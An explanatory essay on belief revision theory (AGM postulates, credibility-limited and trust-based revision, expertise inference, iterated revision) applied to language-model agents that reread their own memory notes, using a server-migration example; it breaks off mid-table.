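# Source-sensitive belief revision for agents that write and reread their own memory

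## The problem and the basic theory of belief revision

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it receives information that conflicts with them. The subject took shape in the 1980s from the combined work of computer scientists, who wanted procedures for updating databases without leaving contradictions in them, and philosophers, who wanted standards for rational changes of opinion. Most of the field still builds on a 1985 theory called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson.

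A source-sensitive account of belief revision also considers where each piece of information came from. People routinely give a rumour less weight than a measurement, for example. An AI agent built on a large language model (a program in which the model reads text, calls tools and acts over many steps) often writes notes for its own later use. When it reads them back, it is one of its own sources, which makes source-sensitive revision more complicated.

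### A running example

Suppose an agent helps maintain a company's computers. A colleague writes to it, "I think the database was moved to the new server." The agent writes a note, "The database is on the new server", and concludes that the old server can be switched off. Days later, in a fresh session, it reads the note. Then a monitoring tool reports that the database is on the old server.

Several details matter in this conflict between two statements. The note leaves out the colleague's hedge, so the agent in the second session may have no way to tell that the note rests on one person's tentative remark. The tool may be right, or it may be showing an outdated record. The conclusion about the old server depends on the note, even if the agent didn't record that dependence.

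A source is whoever or whatever a piece of information came from: a person, a tool, a document, or the agent itself. A report is a statement together with the source that made it. A note is an entry the agent has written into its own memory. The store is the lasting collection of notes and records from which the agent retrieves.

### Why the agent has to reread its notes

A language model produces text from its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its prompt, which is the text it is given. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as memory-less functions, meaning that anything that should carry over from one call to the next must be in the new prompt. Chatbots seem to remember a conversation partly because the software around the model feeds earlier output back in without showing it to the user.

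Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates three things that people call memory. Parametric memory is a lossy compression of the training data, stored in the model's weights. Contextual memory is the current prompt, which the model can use only while it stays inside the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. External memory is what the surrounding product stores outside the model, such as logs, profiles and documents, and selectively puts back into the prompt. According to Lin, a model is "stateless" only in the sense that its weights stay fixed during ordinary use. A product with external memory can still carry a great deal of information from one day to the next.

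Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the engineering problem in a post that VentureBeat quoted: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." So in its second session, the agent in the example has only what it learned in training and what its software puts into the prompt. It learned nothing in training about the example company's database, so until the monitoring tool reports, the note may be its only information about it.

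Why not simply put the whole history into every prompt? Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory*, give three reasons. Histories that span many sessions outgrow any fixed window, the cost of processing a prompt grows with the square of its length, and models often miss facts in the middle of long texts. An external store gets around this by supplying only the entries that bear on the current question. Omri and colleagues divide the work into seven stages, and the database example passes through them like this:

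1. Ingestion: the software takes in the colleague's message, alone or as part of a longer chunk.
2. Construction: the message becomes a record. Some systems keep the raw text or cut it up mechanically. Others have a language model extract facts from it, or let the agent decide what to write. Here "I think" drops out.
3. Storage: the record goes into a searchable index, a graph of linked facts or some other database.
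4. Retrieval: days later, a task involving the servers sets off a search, which returns the note.
5. Prompt assembly: the software places the note in the model's prompt.
6. Generation: the model answers, or acts, with the note in view.
7. Maintenance: the system merges duplicates, resolves conflicts, compresses entries or deletes them.

Consolidation is the rewriting of past interactions or notes into shorter, reusable entries. It can happen when the system first constructs a record and again during maintenance. Omri and colleagues found that in many current systems maintenance is weak or absent, and entries pile up with no policy for removing stale ones.

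The stages form a loop, because what the agent writes in one session can become input in the next. In ordinary document search, by contrast, the collection already exists and the agent's work does not change it. Besides deliberate notes, agents leave behind copies of files they have read, intermediate results and tool outputs. *Memorix* (2026) describes how later sessions frequently reread these as well. What an agent reads can directly affect its behaviour. For example, the version of a manual that a coding agent reads often determines which version of a programming interface its code uses.

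### Belief sets and three ways to change them

The formal theory starts by representing an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences in a logical language. K contains everything that follows logically from its members. If Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of a set A, then K is a belief set exactly when K = Cn(K).

No actual agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. If the belief set K contains "the database is on the new server", it also contains "the database is on the new server or the Moon is hollow", and infinitely many similar sentences. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Logic of Belief Revision" (2006) cites a reading by Isaac Levi that makes this idealisation easier to accept. On his reading, a belief set contains everything the agent's beliefs commit it to, including consequences the agent has never worked out.

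An agent can change a belief set in three ways:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). If p contradicts K, the result is a contradiction, from which every sentence follows.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p without adding its opposite. The result is a part of K that no longer implies p.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and gives up whatever is needed to stay consistent.

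Revision reduces to the other two operations. To revise by p, an agent first gives up ¬p (not-p), then adds p. This is the Levi identity: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

The hard part of belief revision is deciding which beliefs to give up, because logic alone doesn't settle it. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) adapts an example in which John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots. It seems to follow that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then someone learns that it is in Brazil. At least one of the earlier statements has to be given up, but their logical form doesn't determine which.

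*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) makes the choice of which beliefs to give up an explicit part of the theory. To contract a belief set K by p, the agent considers the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. A selection function picks the best of these, and the agent keeps the beliefs that all the chosen subsets share. The paper calls this partial meet contraction and proves that the operations built this way are exactly those that satisfy a short list of postulates. It does not specify which subsets are best.

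For revision, the six basic postulates are these:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent always believes the newest input after revising by it. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the input together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the input doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds it. |
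| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is consistent | The agent ends in contradiction only if the input is itself contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect. |

Two supplementary postulates cover revision by a conjunction. The first is that K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q. The second is that if ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q). Together they imply that if q is consistent with what the agent believes after revising by p, then revising by "p and q" gives the same result as revising by p and then adding q.

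The basic theory implies that if K is consistent and already contains p, then K ∗ p = K, so an agent that rereads p in its own memory doesn't change its belief set. Friedman and Halpern question this in *Belief Revision*. Being told p again might reasonably make the belief firmer, and a firmer belief may survive a later conflict in which it would otherwise have been given up. A plain belief set doesn't record how firmly each belief is held.

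AGM also assumes that the world stays the same while the agent's information about it changes, as Freund and Lehmann (2002) spell out in *Belief revision and rational inference*. Logicians call it updating when an agent changes its beliefs because the world itself has changed, and updating works differently from revision. Suppose an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If it learns that there is a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine. But if it learns that someone has since put a book there, it should conclude nothing about the magazine. In the server example, somebody could have moved the database back in the days between the sessions, in which case the colleague and the tool would both be right. The rest of the example assumes that nobody did.

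### Revision as a choice among possible states

The same theory is easier to picture in terms of possible states of the world. The agent has a plausibility ordering, which ranks these states from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. It believes whatever is true in all the most plausible states. To revise by p, it takes the most plausible of the states where p is true and believes whatever is true in all of them.

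Adam Grove proved in 1988 that every such ordering yields revisions that obey the eight postulates, and that every revision that obeys them can be represented by such an ordering. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave a version of this result for propositional logic with finitely many basic sentences, and Sauerwald (2021) describes an extension of their approach to every logic with a classical semantics of models.

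The example needs only two basic sentences. Let n be "the database is on the new server" and s be "it is safe to switch off the old server". These allow four states. After the first session the agent might rank them as follows, with 0 as the most plausible:

| Rank | n | s | What the state would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | The database has moved, and nothing else needs the old server. |
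| 1 | true | false | The database has moved, but something else still runs on the old server. |
| 2 | false | false | The database is on the old server, which has to stay on. |
| 3 | false | true | The database is on the old server, but nobody uses it any more. |

Only one state has rank 0, and n and s are both true in it, so the agent believes both. Revising by ¬n, the content of the tool's report, rules out the two states where n is true. The more plausible of the remaining two has rank 2, and both n and s are false in it. The agent therefore gives up its conclusion about the old server along with its belief about the database. If the input had been ¬s instead, perhaps because an administrator warned that payroll runs on the old machine, the most plausible remaining state would have been the one at rank 1, and the agent would still have believed that the database had moved.

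Contraction uses the same table. To give up n without accepting its negation, the agent adds the most plausible state in which n is false to those it already takes seriously. It now takes seriously the states at ranks 0 and 2 and believes only n ↔ s, meaning that switching off the old server is safe if and only if the database has moved. Adding ¬n to this gives ¬n and ¬s, in agreement with the Levi identity.

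The agent's revised beliefs depend heavily on the ordering. If we swap ranks 2 and 3, the agent responds to the tool's report by believing ¬n and s. It accepts that the database is on the old server and still thinks it safe to switch that server off. If we put the two states at the same rank, it ends with no opinion about s. All three versions of the agent start from the same belief set and obey every postulate. The postulates even allow an agent that, at the first conflict, keeps only the new input and its consequences.

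Friedman and Halpern conclude from this kind of case that a belief set is not enough to determine a revision, because the revision depends on the ranking behind it. AGM returns a new belief set but no new ranking, so repeated revision needs further theory.

### Belief sets and belief bases

A belief base is another way to represent the missing information. It contains only the statements that the agent holds explicitly. The agent derives all its other beliefs from these statements and gives up a derived belief when the base no longer supports it.

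Two bases can have the same consequences and still give different results when revised. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob holds the first belief and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

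The same thing can happen with the servers. Suppose the agent's base is {n, s}, with "the database is on the new server" and "it is safe to switch off the old server" written down as separate entries. When the agent revises by ¬n, nothing in the base contradicts s, so s stays. Now suppose the base is {n, n → s}, which records that the old server is safe to switch off if the database has moved. This base has the same consequences as the first, but once n is removed, nothing supports s, and the agent stops believing it. With {n, n ↔ s}, the agent would also conclude ¬s, as in the table above. An agent that writes down a conclusion as though it were an independent fact makes that conclusion harder to remove, and keeping it here could lead to the database suddenly going offline.

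For an agent with a store, a belief base looks like a better model than a belief set. A store is finite, while belief sets are infinite. A store may also contain two notes that contradict each other, which a base can represent. An inconsistent belief set contains every sentence of the language, so the original contradiction cannot be distinguished from any other sentence in it. Revision is still hard to compute with bases. Almeida and Casals point out that AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method stays fast on every large case, and that working systems often have to approximate.

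The store is also not a complete list of what a language-model agent believes. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats AGM as a foundation but notes that an agent's beliefs may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and the model's weights. Deleting a note does not remove its content from a summary that already includes it. Treating the store as a belief base is therefore a useful simplification.

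### Every input wins, and no input has a source

Two of AGM's assumptions are questionable in the server example. One is Success, which Freund and Lehmann describe as a policy of treating old beliefs as less reliable than whatever contradicts them. They add that this policy is obviously not right in every situation, and that AGM assumes the agent has some good reason to prefer the new information.

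On Gärdenfors's reading, Success is almost trivial, because the agent revises by p only once it has come to accept p as true. Friedman and Halpern allow that this makes sense, but they point out that the agent must then decide whether to accept what it has seen or heard before the theory applies, and that decision can be most of the problem. In their example, a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones drops a heavy book and a light one from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. This one observation will probably not change the scientist's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the six basic postulates, and logicians have built many operations that drop it.

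For the agent with the note, Success makes the final belief depend on the order in which the agent happens to receive the same two pieces of evidence. It ends up believing that the database is on the old server if it takes in the note before the tool's report, and that the database is not there if it checks the tool before retrieving the note.

The other assumption is easy to miss because it is built into the notation. Revision takes a belief set and a sentence and returns a belief set, so the sentence n is the same input whether it comes from a colleague, a monitoring tool or the agent's own memory. The input also leaves out hedges such as "I think", so revision treats the hesitant message and the flat note identically.

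An objection to Recovery, another AGM postulate, shows why an agent needs to track the sources of its beliefs. Recovery requires that an agent that gives up p by contraction and then adds it back regains all its original beliefs (K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p). Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns from a knowledgeable friend that the book is a historical novel. The reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source confirms that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader again believes that she had a son and a daughter, even though only the novel supports those details. Contraction on a belief base avoids this particular result. But if the reader had also learned Cleopatra's favourite food from the novel, giving up the belief that she had a child would not remove the belief about the food. To withdraw everything learned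 from the novel, the reader needs to know which beliefs came from it.

Friedman and Halpern mention a way to include the source in the input again. When a sensor is unreliable, one can separate its reading from the state of the world it measures, and treat only the reading as the observation. In the server example, the input would then be "the monitoring tool reports the database on the old server". The agent can accept that without hesitation because it has the report in front of it. Whether the database is actually on the old server is a separate question, and the answer depends on how reliable the tool is. The colleague's message can be treated the same way, with its "I think" included. For the note, the input would be that the store contains the sentence "The database is on the new server", and how much the agent can infer from that depends on how the sentence got there.

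## Accepting a report according to how far its source is trusted

Suppose a stranger writes to the agent that the database is on the old server. If the agent revises its beliefs by this message, the Success postulate requires it to believe the stranger as readily as it would believe an administrator who had just checked. Operations that drop this postulate are called non-prioritised revision. *Dynamics of Beliefs* recommends these operations, or merging several sources' statements into one consistent view, when the agent need not believe its input.

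### The argument against Success

The case against Success has five premises:

1. Much of an agent's input consists of reports, in which some source states that p.
2. Sources are sometimes wrong, and an agent often has evidence about which of them are likely to be wrong on which matters.
3. If a source cannot tell whether p is true, its report of p is no reason to believe p.
4. An agent should not start to believe p without a reason.
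5. Under Success, an agent that revises by p believes p, whoever reported it.

It follows that an agent should not respond to every report of p by revising by p under Success.

A defender of AGM can accept all of this and still keep the postulate by adopting Gärdenfors's reading of it. On that reading, the agent first screens its reports, and AGM applies unchanged to those that pass.

This reply saves the postulate but leaves the decision that worried Friedman and Halpern outside the theory. Screening also can't always be a single first step, because later evidence may show that the agent was wrong to reject a report, and a simple filter will already have discarded it.

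The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason to doubt Success, one unrelated to sources. An agent may reasonably find some statements so implausible that nothing could make it believe them.

### Accepting all of a report, part of it or none

Logicians have proposed several precise replacements. In each, K is the agent's belief set, p is the input, and ∗ is an ordinary AGM revision.

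| Operation | Result of revising K by p |
|---|---|
| Screened revision | K ∗ₐ p if p is consistent with A ∩ K; otherwise K |
| Credibility-limited revision | K ∗ p if p ∈ C; otherwise K |
| Two-level credibility-limited revision | K ∗ p if p ∈ C₁; K ∩ (K ∗ p) if p ∈ C₂; otherwise K |
| Selective revision | K ∗ f(p) |

David Makinson proposed screened revision in 1997. According to his abstract on PhilArchive, the agent first decides on a priori grounds whether to revise its beliefs and, if so, revises them in a way that protects the a priori material. In the table, A is the set of protected sentences, and ∗ₐ is a revision that keeps every belief in A.

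Credibility-limited revision instead uses a set C of credible sentences. The agent fully accepts an input in C and ignores any other input. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, list some conditions that C can be required to meet, such as that anything that follows from a credible sentence is also credible and that no contradiction is credible.

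The version with two levels adds a middle option. If p is in C₂, the agent stops believing not-p but doesn't come to believe p. Suppose the agent believes that the database has moved (n) and that it is safe to switch off the old server (s), with the ranking of states used earlier. If the monitoring tool's report of ¬n has only this lower level of credibility, the agent contracts by n and, as before, is left believing only n ↔ s. That seems a sensible response to a tool that sometimes shows outdated records, since the agent stops relying on its note without relying on the tool instead.

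Credibility-limited revision does not protect an agent from a bad source whose claim is consistent with the agent's beliefs. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (Sauerwald, 2024) sets out six postulates for it. One of them, relative success, lets the agent either accept an input or keep its old beliefs unchanged, but another requires it to accept every input that is consistent with those beliefs. An agent with no opinion on whether payroll uses the old server would therefore have to believe the first stranger who said that it does. Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, reject rules of this kind because a claim can fit an agent's beliefs even if the source knows nothing about the matter.

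In selective revision, a function f replaces the input p with another sentence, usually a weaker one that p implies, and the agent revises its beliefs by that sentence. The agent can therefore accept part of a report. Credibility-limited revision of a consistent belief set is the special case in which f leaves credible inputs unchanged and replaces all others with tautologies.

None of these definitions includes a source, so a credible sentence is equally credible whoever reports it. One can give each source its own C or f, but then one has to explain how to determine that C or f.

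### Trust as an ability to tell states apart

Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, derives f from the agent's opinion of what each source is competent to judge. For each source B, the agent has a trust partition, which divides the possible states of the world into non-overlapping groups called cells. The agent trusts B to tell two states apart if and only if they are in different cells.

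Write Π(w) for the cell that contains the state w. When B reports p, the agent takes every cell that contains at least one state where p is true, and joins these cells together:

Π[p] = ⋃ {Π(w) : p is true in w}

The agent then believes whatever is true in the most plausible states of Π[p]. If B can't tell w from v, a report from B that supports w supports v equally, so the agent widens the report until it includes only distinctions that B can make.

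In Hunter's example, a patient with breathing trouble sees a doctor while wearing a jewelled necklace. The doctor says that the patient has a viral infection and that the jewel is not a diamond, both of which contradict what the patient believed. It seems reasonable for the patient to believe the doctor about the infection but ignore the remark about the jewel. If a jeweller had made the same two claims, it would seem reasonable to do the reverse.

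The table ranks the four possible states by how many facts differ from what the patient first believed. States with fewer differences rank as more plausible.

| State | Facts changed | Doctor's cell | Jeweller's cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sick, diamond | 0 | Not sick | Diamond |
| Sick, diamond | 1 | Sick | Diamond |
| Not sick, no diamond | 1 | Not sick | No diamond |
| Sick, no diamond | 2 | Sick | No diamond |

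The doctor's statement is true only in the state "sick, no diamond". The patient doesn't trust the doctor to distinguish this state from "sick, diamond", so the patient takes the report to mean only "you are sick", which is true in both states. Of the two, "sick, diamond" changes fewer facts from what the patient believed before, so the patient ends up believing that they are sick and that the diamond is real.

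Hunter states this result too, but with an ordering that doesn't produce it. That ordering has only two levels, one for the state the patient believes in and one for all other states. The two "sick" states then tie, so after the diagnosis the patient believes only that they are sick and loses their belief in the diamond. The ordering causes this, not the partitions, since ordinary AGM revision by "sick" would have the same effect under it. Booth and Hunter repair the example with three levels, which match the number of changed facts in the table.

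The agent ignores the source completely if all states share one cell, and revises exactly as in AGM if each state has its own cell. As cells are split further, a widened report rules out at least as many states as before. Hunter makes the stronger claim that the states left open by a report from a more broadly trusted source are always among those left open by the same report from a less trusted one. This fails when the report contradicts the agent's beliefs. When the jeweller says that the stone is fake, a patient who trusts the jeweller completely is left with only the state "not sick, no diamond", while a patient who doesn't trust the jeweller at all is left with only "not sick, diamond".

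States can describe expertise that a list of topics for each source can't. For example, a doctor might be an authority on lung infections in factory workers but not in astronauts, and a list of basic facts such as "has a lung infection" can't express that. Booth and Hunter also mention a source that can tell whether at least one of two things is true, but not which.

In the server example, suppose the colleague had written, "The database has moved, so you can switch off the old server", and the agent trusts the colleague only about the database. The report widens to n. With the earlier ranking, the agent still concludes that it is safe to switch off the old server, because s is also true in the most plausible state where n is true. But this conclusion now comes from the agent's own ranking, so trusting the colleague less about s wouldn't prevent it.

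### Bold claims and modest ones

Booth and Hunter prove that an operation satisfies nine postulates exactly when it can be built from trust partitions. The nine don't include Success, which requires the agent to believe every report it receives. They include a replacement, Proxy success, which requires only that every report p implies some statement q that the agent believes afterwards, and that the source would have had the same effect by reporting q instead.

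Trust partitions treat a statement and its negation alike: an agent that would take p from B at face value would also take not-p at face value. Even so, an agent may be willing to believe B's denial of p but not B's assertion of it. Booth and Hunter explain why with a lamp that holds two batteries. The light is bright if both batteries work, dim if only one works, and off if neither does. The agent supplied one battery, which it believes is good. A rival supplied the other, about which the agent has no opinion. The rival tests the lamp in private. The agent trusts the rival to tell bright, dim and off apart, but not to tell which battery is working when the light is dim.

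- If the rival says, "My battery is dead", the report widens to "at most one battery works". The agent believes that its own battery works, so it concludes that the rival's is dead.
- If the rival says, "My battery works", the report widens to "at least one battery works". The agent believed that already and learns nothing. The rival may have seen a dim light and drawn the flattering conclusion.
- If the rival says, "Both batteries work", the agent believes it, because only a bright light fits that report.

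So a rival who wants the agent to believe in the rival's battery does better to make the larger claim. Booth and Hunter call this manipulability. They find it neither surprising nor undesirable, because an agent that trusts someone to draw certain distinctions has to accept the consequences. That is a fair answer if the source is honest, but it is less reassuring for an agent that reads messages from strangers, who can succeed by exaggerating when a modest statement would fail.

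Trust partitions represent only a source's competence. Hunter notes that an agent that suspects a source of lying has little reason to believe any part of the message, and he leaves deception to other models.

### Degrees of trust

When several sources report at once, the agent widens each report separately and keeps only the states that fit every widened report. If the doctor says that the patient is sick and the jeweller says that the stone isn't a diamond, the patient accepts both statements, but would accept neither if the doctor and the jeweller swapped them. If two sources contradict each other on a matter where the agent trusts both, no state fits every widened report and the method gives no answer.

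Hunter solves this by replacing each partition with a set of distances. The distance d(w, v) for a source measures how strongly the agent trusts that source to tell w from v, with 0 meaning not at all. The agent can then set a threshold m and treat states at a distance of m or less as though the source couldn't tell them apart, which widens the source's report to include more states. It uses the lowest threshold, the same for every source, at which at least one state fits all the widened reports.

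Hunter gives distances for a general practitioner and a specialist. Any doctor can recognise an ear infection, but recognising skin cancer usually takes a specialist. For the general practitioner, the distance is 1 between states that differ only in whether the patient has skin cancer, and 2 between all other pairs of different states. For the specialist, it is 2 between every pair of different states. Suppose the specialist reports skin cancer and the general practitioner denies it. At threshold 0, the reports contradict each other. At threshold 1, the agent no longer trusts the general practitioner to tell cancer from no cancer, so the denial widens to include every state. The specialist's report is unaffected, so the agent believes it.

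Hunter's original definition requires distances to obey the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), but this doesn't guarantee that every threshold yields a partition, as Hunter claims it does. Suppose x is at distance 1 from y, y is at distance 1 from z, and x is at distance 2 from z. At threshold 1, x belongs with y and y belongs with z, but x doesn't belong with z. Booth and Hunter fix this by requiring a stricter condition, d(x, z) ≤ max{d(x, y), d(y, z)}, which rules out such cases.

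A common threshold can also discard too much. Suppose two specialists agree that a patient has an ear infection but disagree about skin cancer, and each has a distance of 2 between every pair of states. No state fits both reports until the threshold reaches 2, when both reports widen to include every state. The agent then loses the belief that the patient has an ear infection, although nobody disputed it. Setting larger distances for ear infections than for skin cancer would avoid this, but the agent has to choose the distances well in advance, and the distances are not estimates of how often a source is right.

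### When the agent doesn't know whom to trust

In the methods described so far, the agent knows from the start how far to trust each source. Hunter and Tadey, in *Trust Graphs for Belief Revision*, build a model of trust from the accuracy of a source's past reports. But an agent often has to judge both what is true and how reliable the sources are from the same few reports.

Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, make expertise one of the things the agent has beliefs about. Their sources make reports about several cases, such as different patients. One source is completely reliable, and can stand for the agent's own direct observations. A possible world specifies what is true in each case and also what each source can really tell apart, again as a partition. There are two new kinds of statement:

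- Eᵢ(p) means that source i has expertise on p. It is true if i can tell every state where p is true from every state where p is false. In symbols, Πᵢ[p] contains only states where p is true.
- Sᵢ(p) means that p is sound for i to report. It is true in a given case if the actual state is in Πᵢ[p], so that i cannot rule p out.

For example, if a source has expertise on p but not on q, "p and q" is sound for it whenever p is true, even if q is false. A sound report can therefore be false. But a sound report must be true if the source has expertise on it: Eᵢ(p) ∧ Sᵢ(p) → p. Equivalently, a source whose sound report is false has no expertise on the matter: Sᵢ(p) ∧ ¬p → ¬Eᵢ(p).

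Singleton and Booth then assume that sources report only what is sound for them. In their hospital example, a reliable blood test shows that patient 1 has condition X. Dr A says that patient 2 has X as well, and Dr B says that patient 2 does not. It then emerges that Dr A had earlier said that patient 1 did not have X. The agent can reason as follows:

1. The blood test is reliable, so patient 1 has X.
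2. The doctors contradict each other about patient 2. If both had expertise on X, both would be right, which is impossible. At least one of them lacks it.
3. Dr A's statement about patient 1 was sound, by assumption, but false. So Dr A has no expertise on X.
4. Expertise is the same for every patient, so Dr A's statement about patient 2 tells the agent nothing about whether that patient has X.
5. If the agent is optimistic and supposes that at least one of the doctors has expertise on X, it must be Dr B. Patient 2 therefore doesn't have X.

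A report about one patient has changed the agent's belief about another. Singleton and Booth distinguish knowledge from belief, and the agent knows only what it has derived by step 4. Step 5 is a belief based on optimism. Dr B has no record on condition X, and the agent sides with Dr B only because Dr A's record on it is bad.

Their eight core postulates describe what the agent may know and believe after a sequence of reports.

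| Postulate | In words |
|---|---|
| Closure | Knowledge and belief each include everything that follows from them. |
| Containment | The agent believes everything it knows. |
| Consistency | Knowledge and belief are consistent unless the reliable source contradicts itself about a case. |
| Soundness | If source i reports p in some case, the agent knows that p is sound for i in that case. |
| K-bound | The agent knows only what follows from its prior knowledge and these soundness statements. |
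| Prior-Extension | The agent keeps all its prior knowledge. |
| Rearrangement | The order of the reports makes no difference. |
| Equivalence | Logically equivalent reports have the same effect. |

The postulates and the agent's prior knowledge together determine exactly what the agent knows, but they leave a lot of freedom about what it believes. Suppose the reliable source reports p, and another source reports "not p, but q", which shows that it is not an expert on p. Two of Singleton and Booth's operators satisfy all eight postulates but differ on whether the agent then believes q. Under one, the agent trusts each source on as many basic facts as possible, so it believes q. The other is designed to maximise the number of cells in each source's partition, and it leaves the agent with no opinion on q.

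A third operator gives every possible world a penalty for each report that falls outside its source's expertise in that world, and adds up the penalties. It accepts a report whenever the agent's current beliefs allow that the source is both an expert and right, which Singleton and Booth count in its favour. But because the penalties add up, repeating a report gives it more weight. If one source asserts p about a case and another denies it, the two reports tie. If the first source then repeats its report, the agent accepts p. An agent that reads the same note many times has good reason to avoid this effect of repetition.

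### What if a source lies, or gets worse?

Because the agent assumes that sources are honest, it attributes lies to a lack of expertise. Suppose Dr A is excellent at recognising condition X but lied about patient 1. The agent concludes that Dr A has no expertise on X, and ignoring Dr A on that subject may well be the right response. But the agent may still completely trust Dr A's reports about condition Y, since a lack of expertise on X doesn't imply a lack of expertise on Y. It should doubt those reports as well, because Dr A has lied.

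Honest mistakes cause trouble too, because in this model an expert is never wrong. Suppose the monitoring tool shows the wrong server once, and an administrator whom the agent treats as completely reliable corrects it. The agent then knows that the tool has no expertise on where the database is. Under the postulates knowledge only grows, so the agent can never give this up, however many correct readings follow. Singleton and Booth point out that the model allows only expertise, no expertise, or no opinion on the matter, and they suggest graded expertise as future work.

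They also acknowledge that fixed expertise is a simplification, and an unnatural one if the cases are different points in time. The tool might have been accurate in March but started showing outdated records in April. With fixed expertise, one error in April means the tool never had expertise, so the agent loses its grounds for believing the March readings too. Treating "the tool in March" and "the tool in April" as separate sources would protect the March readings, but then the tool's good record in March would no longer support anything it reports in April.

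### Revising trust and belief together

Yasser and Ismail, in *On the Joint Revision of Belief and Trust*, argue that an agent has to revise its trust and its beliefs together. Suppose a highly trusted source contradicts an old belief, and the agent gives that belief up. The agent may then have reason to trust the source of the old belief less, and so may also have reason to doubt other things that source said, even if they are consistent with the new report. Losing those beliefs may affect its trust in yet more sources, and this may continue for many rounds. Conversely, a new report that confirms an old one makes the old one's source more credible.

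The reader of the novel about Cleopatra had to give up the belief about her favourite food, even though it didn't conflict with the new information. Giving up such a belief goes against the usual principle in belief revision that an agent should change its beliefs as little as possible.

Yasser and Ismail's agent stores beliefs with a grade of strength for each, a grade of trust for each source on each topic, and a history of who reported what. A graph links sources to their reports, reports to the statements they help imply, and statements back to the sources that made them. When a new report of p arrives, only beliefs and sources connected to p or to not-p may change.

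Eight postulates then restrict the changes. One is that a report of p must never strengthen the belief in not-p. This would be wrong for a source that is reliably mistaken, but Yasser and Ismail set such outright mistrust aside. To prevent a source from vouching for itself, another postulate lets it become more trusted after reporting p only if the agent ends up believing p and already had support for p that doesn't depend on that source.

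The postulates limit how trust may change, but they don't specify when it must change. Yasser and Ismail think no general rule could specify this, and they give an example. An agent believes that if S is true then P is true, and that if Q is true then S is false. Jordan reports P and then Q, and the agent believes both. Then Nour, whom the agent trusts more, reports S. The agent accepts S and gives up Q. Jordan was apparently wrong about Q, but Nour's report supports Jordan's report of P. Whether Jordan should now be more or less credible depends on how one weighs the apparent error against the support.

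Hunter, in *Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief*, takes a simpler approach and gives each source a whole-number score. A lower score means more trust, and a source with a score of 0 or below counts as trusted. When the agent makes an observation, it lowers a source's score for each of that source's earlier reports that is consistent with the observation, and raises it for each one that isn't. It then goes back to its original beliefs, revises them by the reports of all the sources it now trusts, and finally revises by the observation.

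In Hunter's example, an investigator trusts Juan (score −1) but not Alma (score 1). Alma reports that someone forced the door and that there is a crowbar in the house. Juan reports that neither is true. The investigator then finds a crowbar. If each change in trust moves a score by 2 points, Juan's score rises to 1 and Alma's falls to −1. The investigator now trusts only Alma, and so believes her report that someone forced the door, which they had originally dismissed.

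If Juan starts at −3, he ends at −1, level with Alma, and the investigator uses both reports. In Hunter's result, the investigator now believes that nobody forced the door, which Hunter attributes to Juan's strong reputation. But the order of the reports also matters. If states are ranked by the number of facts changed at each step, then with these scores the investigator believes whichever of the two spoke last, in this case Juan, about the door.

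Counting mere consistency as a success is also too generous, since a source could build up trust by reporting things that nobody will ever check. Hunter's software is stricter and gives credit only if the observation implies the report. Under that rule, Alma would get no credit for the crowbar, because finding it doesn't imply that someone forced the door.

The investigator could return to Alma's report only because they had kept it, with her name on it, after deciding not to believe it. The agent with the server note wrote down only "The database is on the new server", with no record that a colleague had reported it. If the colleague turns out to have been wrong about several other machines, the agent can't tell from the note that this claim came from the same person.

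## Whether later reports should override earlier ones

Suppose the agent's colleague tells it on Monday that the database has moved, and on Thursday the monitoring tool reports that the database is on the old server. Under Success, the agent believes the report it takes in last, here the tool's. Most theories of repeated revision accept this preference for the latest input but disagree about how much of the earlier input the agent should keep.

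AGM doesn't settle whether later reports should override earlier ones, since it doesn't give the agent a new plausibility ordering for the next revision. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, found AGM too weak to protect conditional beliefs. An agent conditionally believes q given p if it would believe q after revising by p. Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates, C1 to C4, and other logicians later added Independence.

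In the table, E is the agent's state, which consists of its beliefs and its plausibility ordering, and B(E) is its belief set. E ∗ p ∗ q is the agent's state after revising by p and then by q. A "p-state" is a possible state of the world in which p is true.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | Condition on the ordering when the agent revises by p |
|---|---|---|---|
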